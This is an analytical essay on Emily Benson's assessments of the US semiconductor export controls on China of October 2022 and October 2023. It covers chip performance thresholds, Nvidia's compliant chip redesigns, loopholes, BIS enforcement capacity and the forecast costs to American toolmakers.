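# Emily Benson on the US semiconductor export controls of October 2022 and October 2023

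## What did the October 2022 rules restrict, and what did Benson think they were for?

In 2023, the trade and technology analyst Emily Benson wrote a series of assessments of the US controls on semiconductor exports to China. She was then a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and by July was also director of its Project on Trade and Technology. By October 2025, according to Institut Montaigne's *Three Questions to Emily Benson* (2025), she was Head of Strategy at Minerva Technology Futures and held a non-resident post at CSIS.

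The controls came in two sets. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces most export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. On 17 October 2023 it announced a revision. Benson's main writings on the subject are:

- *Bargaining Chips*, an essay for The Diplomat, January 2023, by Benson alone.
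- *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a CSIS report of 1 March 2023, with Gregory Allen, who directs the think tank's AI centre.
- *Chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains*, an article for the Hinrich Foundation, 11 July 2023, with William Reinsch, who once ran BIS.
- "Export Controls as an Instrument of Foreign Policy", a chapter with Catharine Mouradian in the CSIS compendium *The Post-October 7 World*, 28 September 2023.
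- *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, a CSIS commentary of 18 October 2023, by Benson alone.

The last is the central one because Benson is its only author and it looks back at the October 2022 rules from the day after the October 2023 rules came out.

### How a US export control works

Export controls are laws and regulations that a government uses to restrict and monitor what leaves the country. Benson and Mouradian say the main purpose of these controls is to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The US system starts with a list in which BIS describes goods, software and know-how by technical specification and sets the destinations for which each needs a licence. Two other controls add to the list. One depends on use, so an ordinary component needs a licence if the exporter knows it will end up in, say, a missile programme. The other depends on the buyer. BIS keeps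 an Entity List of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence.

How restrictive a licence requirement is depends on how officials treat applications. For most of the October 2022 rules, they reviewed applications under a presumption of denial, which means refusal unless there is a strong reason to approve. Allen, writing without Benson in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), called the policy "de jure a new license requirement but de facto a ban".

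These controls apply only to goods over which the United States claims jurisdiction. These include goods of US origin and, under the foreign direct product rule, goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts. The Trump administration had used this rule to close a gap in its controls on the Chinese company Huawei, and the Biden administration used it against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

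### What the October 2022 rules covered

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the legal text of the rules, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two thresholds. Its interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, had to be at least 600 gigabytes per second. Its computing power, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers meets the computing threshold exactly (600 × 8 = 4,800), as does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

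Allen explained the double test by how AI developers use chips. They train and run large models on many chips wired together in a data centre, so testing for interconnect speed as well as computing power restricts the chips suited to that work and leaves powerful games console chips unrestricted. The double test also let designers avoid the restriction by slowing the interconnect and keeping the computing power, as Nvidia did with its A800 and H800. A separate control covered supercomputers, which BIS defined as systems with at least 100 petaflops of double-precision computing power (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second), or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. Many chips below the double test's thresholds also needed a licence if they were for use in those machines.

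The best-known thresholds for chipmaking tools describe factories, not machines. BIS did put some tools on its list outright, among them advanced equipment for depositing thin layers of metal. The wider control applied to any item under US jurisdiction, spare parts included, if the exporter knew it was going to a factory in China that made any of the following:

- logic chips at a process node of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors;
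- DRAM, the short-term memory in computers, at 18 nanometres or below;
- NAND, the long-term storage memory, with 128 layers or more.

Many tools are used to make both older and newer generations of chips. Benson and Mouradian point out that such a tool could still go to a Chinese factory that made only older chips. Another clause covered goods for Chinese firms trying to build their own chipmaking tools.

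The rules also required "US persons", which include companies as well as individuals, to get a licence to ship or service tools for those same advanced factories, even if the tools were foreign and outside US jurisdiction. Because the machines need constant attention from their suppliers' engineers, this requirement affected factories that already had their equipment. *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a legal note for the American Society of International Law, reports that numerous American executives, engineers and scientists in China's chip industry resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other posts.

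One large exception covered tools going to factories in China whose owners are headquartered in the United States or certain partner countries. BIS would decide those applications case by case, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix got one-year licences. BIS expected the whole package to lead to about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, 1,600 of them for chips and related items.

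Benson and Mouradian misdescribe one detail of the package when they write that it banned the transfer of controlled items and data to foreign nationals inside the United States. US law treats such a transfer as a "deemed export", and the BIS text exempts deemed exports from the new China licence requirement.

### Whole-country controls and military-civil fusion

Benson described the purpose of the rules in two ways. In the October 2023 commentary, it was to restrain China's military modernisation by controlling advanced AI chips, which Benson thought the 2023 update left unchanged. The January 2023 essay describes a broader purpose and doesn't mention the military, with the rules "aimed at degrading Chinese AI capabilities".

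Military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of removing barriers between the defence sector and civilian research and industry, links the two. If the army can have whatever a commercial laboratory has, a government that wants to hold back military AI must hold back commercial AI too. On Benson's account, the controls therefore cover the whole country, because the US assumes that "it is no longer possible to distinguish" military from non-military buyers there.

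BIS made the milder claim that fusion makes it "more difficult to tell" which items are for forbidden uses. Allen gives a case that supports the stronger version. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. The university later built world-leading supercomputers with the same banned line of chips, which it got through shell companies. Benson and Mouradian cite Reinsch's surmise that BIS had probably given up looking for "reliable" buyers in China without admitting it, partly because Beijing had cracked down on the firms that used to vet them. They compare the resulting policy with that of COCOM, the Western export control body of the Cold War, whose members controlled goods by destination because they expected anything sold to the Soviet Union to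 reach its military.

The comparison fits AI chips better than chipmaking tools. No buyer in China could expect a licence for a chip above the performance threshold, regardless of who owned the company. For tools, BIS still distinguished between buyers, but now by the owner's nationality.

### From delaying to degrading

Reinsch and Benson write that for nearly thirty years the United States had tried to keep China one or two generations behind in technology. As new technology appeared, BIS raised the level of the controls and allowed the older generation to be sold. This kept the most advanced technology from China, gave American firms revenue that they spent on research, and gave Chinese firms less reason to develop substitutes. They think Washington dropped this policy because relations had worsened and because sales of older technology were doing less to discourage substitutes, since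 China had set out to develop its own technology anyway.

Jake Sullivan, then National Security Advisor, announced the change in a speech three weeks before the rules. He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough, and that in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips the country "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Benson and Mouradian report that the speech was commonly read as a move from "delaying" foreign military capabilities to "degrading" them. Wonho Yeon, who wrote the South Korean chapter of the same compendium, suspects a more specific trigger, the July 2022 news that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made 7-nanometre chips with older equipment.

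Benson's writings do not distinguish between two meanings of "degrade". It can mean that China stands still while others advance, so that its relative position worsens, or that China is pushed below what it can already do. A later review, CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, uses roughly the first sense, describing a slow effect on AI capabilities. Allen used the second in 2022, and the rule text supports his reading in at least one place. SMIC was already making 14-nanometre chips, so its production line was caught by the factory threshold and was no longer entitled to American parts and service. For AI chips the first sense fits better, because the rules did not take away chips that Chinese firms already had.

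Both senses depend on a fixed threshold. The figure of 4,800 does not rise as chips improve, so more products exceed it with each new generation, and products that were once exceptional become ordinary but stay on the list. Benson wrote in the January essay that the scope of covered goods "will necessarily increase". Reinsch and Benson concluded that enforcement would therefore get harder and the cost to American producers would grow.

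This describes the 2022 design correctly, but as a forecast it wrongly assumed that Washington would keep the same limits. BIS rewrote the chip test in October 2023 to tighten it, and Benson noted then that the government expected to update the rules annually. In October 2025 she told Institut Montaigne that the Trump administration had lifted the ban on exports of Nvidia AI chips to China. She likened the reasoning to the post-Cold War view that sales abroad create a lasting dependence on US technology, which is close to the policy the 2022 rules had replaced.

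### The security case and the suspicion of protectionism

Benson and Mouradian accept the security case for controlling advanced AI chips but complain that Washington explained it poorly. Officials claimed to have irrefutable evidence that China used Western technology in its military programmes, but companies and allies remained wary, and sceptics could argue that protectionism was the real motive. That argument was easier to make because Congress had passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with some $52 billion for the domestic chip industry, only two months before the rules came out.

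BIS had published a justification, and parts of it were specific. It named the National University of Defense Technology, which used US processors in its Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers, and said it believed those machines were used in nuclear explosive activities. It also cited the US intelligence community's 2021 assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. BIS was much less specific about AI. It asserted that China uses advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and to watch its citizens, but it named no such system and gave no evidence that a foreign ministry could check. Since the policy centred on AI chips, Benson and Mouradian's complaint seems fair.

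The suspicion they describe was real. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of having "overstretched the notion of national security" and took the matter to the World Trade Organization. China's objection was to be expected, so what friendly observers wrote in the same CSIS compendium is stronger evidence. Yeon describes the technological side of US policy as containing China's rise. Francesca Ghiretti and Antonia Hmaidi, in the chapter on the European Union, report that Europe does not completely accept the American arguments.

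Better communication, with more evidence, might have convinced allies that the Chinese army uses American chips. But it would not have resolved a question raised by Sullivan's speech, which was at what point a policy of seeking the largest possible lead goes beyond military concerns.

### Did the rules bar Dutch EUV machines from China?

Benson's January essay wrongly says that the foreign direct product rule stopped the Netherlands from selling extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China. These machines print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, and the Dutch company ASML has a near monopoly on them. Benson reasoned that the rule covered them because they contain US inputs, and that BIS would presumptively deny a licence. According to Ghiretti and Hmaidi, the United States did not originally apply the rule to chipmaking tools.

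The BIS text bears them out. It contains three new foreign direct product provisions:

- The one for advanced computing covers chips above the thresholds, computers and assemblies of the same performance, and related technology.
- The one for supercomputers covers foreign goods that the seller knows will go into a Chinese supercomputer or into making its parts.
- The one for the Entity List covers foreign goods for 28 named Chinese organisations, mostly supercomputing centres, chip designers, AI companies and universities. SMIC is not among them.

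A Dutch machine could have fallen under the supercomputer or Entity List provision in unusual circumstances, but an ordinary sale to a Chinese chip factory fell under none of the three provisions. BIS wrote the control on US persons for foreign-made tools "not subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. It would have had little need for that control if the foreign direct product rule had already covered those tools.

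Benson's mistake was partly excusable, and others made it too. BIS's preamble loosely describes the advanced computing provision as if it also covered goods for producing chips in China, but the operative text contains no such wording. The American Society of International Law's note also includes chipmaking equipment among the goods covered. Benson and Mouradian repeated the claim in September 2023, when they wrote that the new provisions affected ASML and would have let Washington enforce its controls if the Dutch government had refused to act.

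China could not buy EUV machines because the Trump administration had earlier pushed the Dutch government to block a sale. Yeon dates the block to 2019. So Benson was right that China could not buy the machines but wrong about the reason. On her reading, Washington already had a veto over ASML's sales to China. But the text of this rule gave it no veto over an ordinary sale, and it had to bargain for restrictions on ASML's older machines in the deal with Japan and the Netherlands. This strengthens her argument in the same essay that the controls could not last without allies.

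## What gaps did Benson see in the 2022 rules, and did the 2023 update close them?

In her CSIS commentary of 18 October 2023, Benson described the 2023 update mainly as an attempt by BIS to close loopholes that had weakened the October 2022 rules. She mentioned five: chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall under the limits, purchases through Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, shipments through third countries, chipmaking tools missing from the US list but present on the Japanese and Dutch ones, and rented cloud computing. The update addressed the first four and left cloud computing for later.

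Benson describes three rules:

- The chip rule changes the test for AI chips, applies it to 43 more countries and restricts sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad.
- The tool rule adds several dozen kinds of chipmaking tools to the control list and covers 22 more countries.
- The third rule puts 13 more organisations on the Entity List, including the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads. Chip factories outside China also need a licence to supply them.

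### How the A800 escaped the October 2022 rules

Nvidia's A100, a chip for AI data centres, reached the October 2022 rules' limits on both computing power and interconnect speed. Its datasheet lists 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 312 by the bit length of 16 gives 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. Its interconnect speed is 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit.

Nvidia made the A800 for Chinese customers. According to Lenovo Press, which publishes product guides for the server maker Lenovo, the A800 differs from the A100 only in its interconnect, which runs at 400 gigabytes per second. *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, a Lenovo Press guide, lists the same 312 trillion operations per second for the A800. So Chinese companies could buy all the computing power of the A100 without a licence. Nvidia did much the same with the H800, its Chinese version of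 the newer H100. In the 2023 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security conceded that some chips outside its limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

### The new test for chips

As Benson reported, the update dropped interconnect speed from the test. In one passage of the preamble, BIS states that the new control keeps it, but the control itself contains no such criterion. The control does keep the measure of computing power, now called total processing performance. The A800 needs a licence on that measure alone, because it scores 4,992 and the threshold is 4,800. Nvidia (2023) listed the A800 and H800 among the affected chips in a filing to investors on the day of the announcement.

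BIS also defined the calculation more tightly, because companies had complained that it could be done in several ways. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. BIS ignores the doubled speed that manufacturers often advertise for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros. The A100's datasheet lists 624 trillion operations per second for sparse calculations, but BIS counts only the 312 trillion listed for ordinary ones.

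The second measure, performance density, is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added it to stop buyers from getting around the performance limit by combining many smaller chips. If a designer splits a chip with a performance of 4,992 and an area of 800 square millimetres into three equal chips, each has a performance of only 1,664, but its density is still 6.24 (4,992 ÷ 800), which is high enough to require a licence. Four equal chips would each have a performance of 1,248 and fall outside the density limits, which start at a performance of 1,600. The area includes only logic circuits made with modern, non-planar transistors, so adding cheap older silicon to a chip doesn't lower its density.

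The BIS text sorts chips into two tiers:

- The upper tier contains chips with a performance of 4,800 or more, and chips with a performance of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.
- The lower tier contains chips with a performance from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92, and chips with a performance of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92.

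Benson's colleagues Reinsch, Matthew Schleich and Thibault Denamiel misstate one of these figures in CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023), giving the upper density limit for the first group in the lower tier as 2.92 instead of 5.92. By their figure, a chip with a performance of 3,000 and a density of 3 would be outside the controls, but it is in the lower tier.

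### The "gray zone"

Benson described a "gray zone" for chips that fall outside the technical limits but defeat the purpose of the rules. She thought it was largely aimed at chips like the A800, the H800 and Intel's Gaudi2.

The legal text differs from this account in two ways. First, it sets separate numerical limits for the gray zone, which covers data-centre chips in the lower tier and chips with a performance of 4,800 or more that their makers don't design or market for data centres. Second, the gray zone excludes the A800 and H800 because they are data-centre chips in the upper tier. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) confirms this, reporting that on 23 October the US government told Nvidia that the controls already applied to its data-centre products with a performance of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800.

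A company that wants to sell a gray-zone chip to China must notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to review the notification. If they don't object, the company can ship without a licence, though never to a military user. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year and only 200 more licence applications.

Benson also wrote that most chips for consumer goods such as cars and phones would get a "presumption of approval". But in the legal text, this phrase describes how BIS treats licence applications for certain countries, and consumer chips below the 4,800 performance threshold need no licence under this control. Her practical point was still right, since the rule did not restrict most consumer chips.

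### The H20

Nvidia soon designed chips to fit the new limits. By the end of 2023 it had samples of three for the Chinese market, the H20, L20 and L2. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, described them as "perfectly straddling the line" on performance and density.

The H20's figures support this. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* puts its speed at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 2,368 (148 × 16). A chip of moderate density enters the lower tier at 2,400. The H20 would have reached that score at 150 trillion operations, and Nvidia would have had to notify BIS. A chip scoring between 1,600 and 2,400 can still enter the lower tier if its density is at least 3.2, but TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives the H20's density as 2.9.

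| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Total processing performance | Interconnect speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rules | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence needed |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No licence |

The H20 has less than half the A800's computing power, so by that measure the update forced Nvidia to sell China a weaker chip. But because BIS had dropped the interconnect test, Nvidia could give the H20 an interconnect more than twice as fast as the A800's. Its memory also delivers data about twice as fast. Both matter for running a finished language model, which often depends more on moving data than on arithmetic. SemiAnalysis calculated that one of the three new chips was over 20% faster than the unrestricted H100 at this work. The update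 therefore closed the A800 loophole, but it was much better at limiting China's chips for training models than its chips for running them.

### Subsidiaries and third countries

The October 2022 chip controls depended on a chip's destination, so a Chinese company could buy chips through a subsidiary in another country. BIS cited press reports that companies were doing this. It also cited reports that Chinese companies were operating data centres abroad with controlled chips.

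The update added an ownership test. A chip in either tier now needs a licence, wherever it is going, if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This covers, for example, a Chinese cloud company that buys chips for its own data centre in Germany. Benson saw the test as one of the chip rule's main measures against circumvention.

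The test works only if the seller can find out who owns the buyer. BIS asked companies whether they could get that information. A shell company with hidden owners is harder to identify than a subsidiary that carries its parent's name.

The chip rule also dealt with transshipment, in which a buyer in a third country sends the goods on to China. It required licences for exports to three groups of countries that BIS had already listed because of national security concerns, missile proliferation or an arms embargo. Benson counts 43 additional countries, and her colleagues say "over 40". Nvidia named Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam among them.

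Benson's example of a risky country is Kyrgyzstan, which had traded few chips before showing an "anomalous uptick". The uptick is a reasonable warning sign but weak evidence of AI chips reaching China, because she gives no figures and doesn't say what kind of chips they were or where they went next.

For most of the added countries, BIS presumes it will approve a licence. The exceptions are countries under an arms embargo and buyers whose parent company is in one. The requirement mainly makes sellers tell the government about a sale in advance, which helps only if officials can recognise a false buyer.

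### Chipmaking tools

Benson's fourth gap came from the January 2023 deal with Japan and the Netherlands. Both countries had since published their own lists of controlled chipmaking tools, and the US list covered fewer tools in some areas. The second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), added equipment for wet chemical processing, dry etching and several kinds of deposition. Benson says most of the additions were for making logic chips below 16 nanometres, and the aim was to match the allies' lists.

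The update brought US controls up to the level of allied controls on some tools, but Benson noticed that it also created a new mismatch. US limits on some deep ultraviolet lithography machines, the generation before EUV, were now stricter than the Dutch ones. She expected this to lead to another round of diplomacy, since the United States now needed its allies to catch up.

Benson's count of 22 countries added to the tool controls may be one too high. Reinsch, Schleich and Denamiel give a total of 23. If that total includes China and Macau, which the controls already covered, the 2023 update added 21.

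The rule also clarified what US persons may do for Chinese chip factories. It exempted some who work for companies from allied countries, which reduced the conflict between the US controls and those countries' industries.

### Rented cloud computing

A Chinese company can use AI chips by renting time on them in a data centre abroad and sending its work over the internet. The chips never enter China, so a control on exporting them doesn't apply. In their CSIS explainer, Reinsch, Schleich and Denamiel cite the Chinese AI company iFlytek, which had rented access to Nvidia A100s through third parties.

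The ownership test closed only part of this gap. A seller needs a licence to supply chips for a Chinese company's own data centre in Singapore, but the Chinese company can rent the same chips from an American company's data centre there without anyone needing a licence.

A company that commented on the October 2022 rules warned BIS that Chinese users could move their work to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States. BIS replied that it was "also concerned" and was still considering what to do. In the 2023 update, it asked cloud companies whether they could tell when a customer was developing a large AI model with dangerous capabilities, and whether BIS should require them to verify their customers' identities.

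Benson listed cloud workarounds among the problems the administration still had to solve. The update made chips harder to buy, which gave Chinese companies more reason to rent them.

### Whack-a-mole

The sequence from the A100 to the A800 to the H20 reflects a cycle in which BIS publishes an exact limit, Nvidia designs a chip just below it, and BIS has to move the limit. If BIS never revised its rules, each workaround would become permanent. Vague limits would be harder to design around, but companies wouldn't know what they could sell.

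Benson broadly accepted this argument for frequent revision. She took the plan for annual updates as a sign that the government understood that "shifting targets" would be key to making the rules work.

The drawback is uncertainty for companies. The A800 was legal to export for about a year. When BIS announced the update on 17 October 2023, Nvidia told investors that the rule would take effect 30 days after publication. It warned that it might be unable to finish products on time or support existing customers, and might have to move some operations out of the affected countries. Six days later, the government told Nvidia that the controls on its most powerful data-centre chips applied immediately.

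After the October 2022 rules, companies asked BIS for more notice. One said that the rules were so complex that only a small group of specialists could fully understand them, and that other firms might stop legal sales to be safe. BIS disagreed that the rules were that complex. It defended the short notice by arguing that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and machines.

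BIS did ask for ideas that might end the cycle. One was a chip that works normally within a group of up to 256 but exchanges data outside the group only very slowly, at no more than one gigabyte per second. Such chips could train small or medium models, and BIS could exempt them from the controls. Because this would restrict what buyers can do with the chips, BIS would have less need to keep revising the limit on each chip's power. The restriction would work only if buyers couldn't disable it, and BIS asked for designs that would be hard to circumvent.

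### Could BIS enforce the rules?

Benson summed up the update as "a far taller fence around a yard that is expanding, however incrementally", and said it would require better enforcement. She had already studied enforcement with Allen and Reinsch. Their December 2022 CSIS report, *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, draws on interviews with more than 50 people, including current and former officials, industry executives and technology experts.

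The interviewees said BIS's main trade database was so unreliable that the same search, run twice in a row, could return different records. They said analysts worked mostly with Google searches and Microsoft Excel. One interviewee estimated that enforcement officers spent 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analysing it. The Commerce Department's own data covered only direct exports from the United States, so it didn't show goods that a buyer in a third country sent on to China.

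Former officials said that the Russian or Chinese military could sometimes set up a shell company in days, while uncovering its illegal activity could take years. Analysts had to spend weeks or months assembling evidence to put a company on the Entity List, and the owners could then start another one. One former official thought that thousands of organisations belonged on the list but were missing because BIS lacked the staff to investigate them.

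BIS's workload had grown faster than its budget. It processed 41,446 licence applications in fiscal year 2021, 9.4% more than the year before, while its funding for export controls had fallen in real terms since 2020. For fiscal year 2023, the Biden administration asked Congress for an extra $66 million. The authors calculated that $36 million of this was for a new programme to police imports of foreign technology and $23 million only made up for inflation, leaving about $7 million for everything else. The administration had drawn up the request before the new controls on Russia and China.

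Allen, Benson and Reinsch proposed a further $44.6 million a year:

- $25 million, for five years, for data, software, training and specialist analysts.
- $18.4 million for 48 more enforcement posts.
- $1.2 million for secure rooms in which the new staff could handle classified material.

They argued that BIS needed the positions because its investigators already had more cases than they could handle, and better software would find more suspicious companies. They gave the hypothetical example of a system that detects when a "tractor manufacturer" in Eastern Europe has the same phone number as a supplier of engines to the Russian military.

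One of the study's funders had a commercial interest in its advice. Accrete AI, which sells software for tracing companies' hidden business links, says it "co-commissioned" the study with Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic organisation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The study acknowledges "generous support" from both but doesn't use the word "commissioned". Accrete cites the study on a page promoting its product for export control work. It also overstates the study's estimate that analysts could become five to ten times as productive, reporting it as a tenfold increase.

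This matters most for the $25 million and the productivity estimate, which rest partly on information from technology companies. The descriptions of crashing databases came from current and former officials, who had less to gain from a software contract. Nearly half of the proposed money was for investigators and secure rooms, which Accrete doesn't sell.

The 2023 update made the weaknesses described in the study more important, because BIS now had to look for hidden Chinese owners anywhere in the world, watch for diversion through about 40 more countries and answer about 3,000 notifications a year, each within 25 days. Whether the measures against subsidiaries and transshipment would work depended more on whether BIS got the staff and tools to apply them than on the wording of the new rules.

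## What did Benson expect the controls to cost US companies?

Benson expected the first losses to fall mainly on American makers of chipmaking tools, and she thought these losses would make diplomacy harder. Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran BIS, had said the United States acted alone partly to show allies that it "had skin in the game". Benson replied in her January 2023 essay that large drops in revenue at American firms were unlikely to reassure the allies that Washington wanted to follow its example.

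### The toolmakers' forecasts

The essay cites forecasts from Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, and gives each company's expected loss as a percentage of its revenue. Two of the three percentages are wrong because the loss and the revenue cover periods of different lengths.

Benson puts KLA's 2023 loss at nearly $900 million, or 33% of revenue, which implies annual revenue of about $2.7 billion. But KLA's *Letter to Shareholders* (2022) gives $2.724 billion as the revenue for a single quarter, July to September 2022. KLA reported revenue of $5.71 billion for the second half of 2022 and $4.79 billion for the first half of 2023, or about $10.5 billion over those 12 months. The forecast loss of $600–900 million was therefore 6–9% of annual revenue.

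Benson made the opposite mistake with Applied Materials. Her figure of "up to 2.3 percent" compares a loss of $550 million in one quarter with about $24 billion, roughly a year's revenue. Before the rules came out, Applied Materials (2022) had expected sales of $6.65 billion in that quarter, so it stood to lose up to 8% of the quarter's sales.

| Company | Forecast loss | Period | Benson's percentage | Share of revenue over a matching period |
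|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lam Research | $2–2.5 billion | 2023 | 14.5% | 12–14.5% |
| Applied Materials | $250–550 million | Quarter to October 2022 | Up to 2.3% | 4–8% |
| KLA | $600–900 million | 2023 | 33% | 6–9% |

By Benson's figures, the controls hit KLA about 14 times as hard as Applied Materials. When the figures compared cover matching periods, the two companies were about equally exposed, and Lam was the most exposed. TechNode's *Lam Research could lose 30% of revenue due to US chip restrictions* (2022) reports that mainland China provided 30% of Lam's revenue in the latest quarter, but the headline wrongly presents that share as the expected loss.

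The forecasts were also rougher than the essay suggests. KLA's was a gross figure, and the company expected to sell some of the affected machines to other customers, who were already facing long waits. Lam made its forecast during a slump in memory chips. MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* records that Lam expected industry-wide spending on chipmaking tools to fall by more than 20% in 2023. A bad year for Lam would therefore not by itself show how much the controls had cost the company.

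### From lost sales to less research

In their July 2023 article, Reinsch and Benson described how modest early losses could grow. They expected chip designers to lose little at first because the rules covered few chips. Nvidia's position fits this. S&P Global reported that a licence requirement of August 2022 put about $400 million of Nvidia's quarterly sales to China at risk, the same amount as Applied Materials' central estimate. But Nvidia would lose those sales only if customers refused its alternative chips, and it soon had the A800 to offer. Toolmakers had nothing to offer restricted factories, because the rules covered even spare parts.

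The losses would grow as chips improved and more of them crossed the fixed threshold. With less revenue, American companies could run short of capital and spend less on research for next-generation products. Meanwhile, Chinese firms would develop substitutes, and the gap in the market would attract companies from other countries. Eventually, foreign firms might start "designing out" US technology, which means building products without it so that US controls don't apply.

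American chip companies made the argument about research before Benson did. They predicted that the controls would significantly reduce their roughly 50% share of world chip sales, and with it their money for research, according to CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, from late 2022. CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, a 2024 memo by Kirti Gupta, Chris Borges and Andrea Leonard Palazzi, describes a worst case in which lost revenue and lost competitiveness worsen each other in a "death spiral".

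I'd expect this to happen only if a company had little money to spare, and KLA had plenty.

In the year to September 2022, the company had $3.14 billion of free cash flow, the cash left after running costs, including research, and capital spending. It spent about $1.2 billion a year on research and returned $5.2 billion to shareholders, partly with borrowed money. A company in that position can lose $900 million of sales and cut share buybacks instead of research. A 2024 CSIS study of thirty firms, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites, found no negative effect on innovation. This is evidence against an early decline, but the study came only two years after the rules, and the chain of effects Reinsch and Benson describe would take longer.

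### The satellite precedent

Reinsch and Benson use the American satellite industry as their example of designing out. US controls on commercial communications satellites in the late 1990s and early 2000s led foreign companies to build satellites without American parts. They write that the US share of the world market fell from 75% to 25% in a few years, but they give no source for the figures and don't separate the effect of the controls from other causes.

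They concede that chips are harder. Entering the industry takes a lot of capital and expertise, and in mid-2023 no country seemed able to make chips or chipmaking tools entirely without US technology. But they add that the "short run" in this industry is only a few years.

The foreign direct product rule also weakens the comparison for chips. A satellite maker could escape the controls by replacing American components, but a chipmaker would also need a factory without American machines. According to Benson and Mouradian, US firms held 71% of the world market for process control equipment, which inspects and measures chips during manufacture, and 64% of the market for deposition equipment. Eleven kinds of advanced American tools had no foreign substitute.

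The precedent fits the tools themselves better. In 2022 the foreign direct product rule did not cover most foreign-made tools, so a supplier whose machines had little American content could sell them in China, but it had difficulty building machines as good as the American ones.

There is some recent evidence that customers are leaving, though for a reason Reinsch and Benson didn't stress. In a March 2026 survey of semiconductor and information technology companies, reported in CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, 54% said they had lost business because of delays in getting export licences. Of the companies surveyed, or apparently only of those that had lost business, 58% had lost customers to foreign competitors. The companies reported these losses themselves, and they have an interest in faster licensing. Losing a customer to a foreign rival is also a much smaller step than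 an industry removing American technology from its products.

### Would the sales move elsewhere?

In their March 2023 report, Allen and Benson described a much better outcome. If allies adopted matching controls and governments subsidised new chip factories outside China, toolmakers might face "merely a geographic customer realignment" and no overall fall in sales. They thought this would take "more than a few strokes of luck".

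Benson's January essay had already listed some possible new customers. Micron had announced a $100 billion investment in New York, while TSMC planned to invest $40 billion in Arizona and Intel $20 billion in Ohio. Such factories need the same kinds of machines that American firms could no longer sell to advanced Chinese factories.

KLA's results suggest that its sales did not disappear and, for several years, did not shift away from China. KLA reported $7.24 billion of revenue for the nine months to March 2024, 11% less than a year earlier. Revenue then grew strongly, and AP's *KLA* (2026) puts it at $13.58 billion for the year to June 2026, 29% above the year to June 2023.

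China accounted for 31% of KLA's revenue in the quarter before the rules came out. The Henry Fund (2026), an investment fund run by students at the University of Iowa, puts the share at 33% in fiscal year 2025. KLA's Chinese revenue rose from $1.83 billion in 2021 to $4.04 billion in 2025, according to the data site OpenCapital.

One reason is that the controls still let China's older factories buy many American tools. In spring 2023, Export Compliance Daily reported that KLA had resumed some shipments after the US government clarified the rules, and that makers of older chips were investing more than the company had expected. Reinsch and Benson had warned that the controls might increase China's overcapacity in older chips and so reduce US firms' revenue. That overcapacity is a real danger for American chipmakers, but the expansion behind it meant more orders for toolmakers.

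Trade figures also suggest that early losses were smaller than forecast. Gupta and colleagues cite a count by the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator in which US exports of chipmaking tools to China fell only from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion in 2023. Lam and KLA together had forecast losses of at least $2.6 billion. But the companies were estimating how much more they would have sold without the controls, while the trade figures compare one year with the next. Chinese buyers were also stockpiling. In an online article, Vandenbroeck puts China's imports of chipmaking equipment from all countries at a record of about $26 billion in the first seven months of 2024, and names Applied Materials among the firms that benefited.

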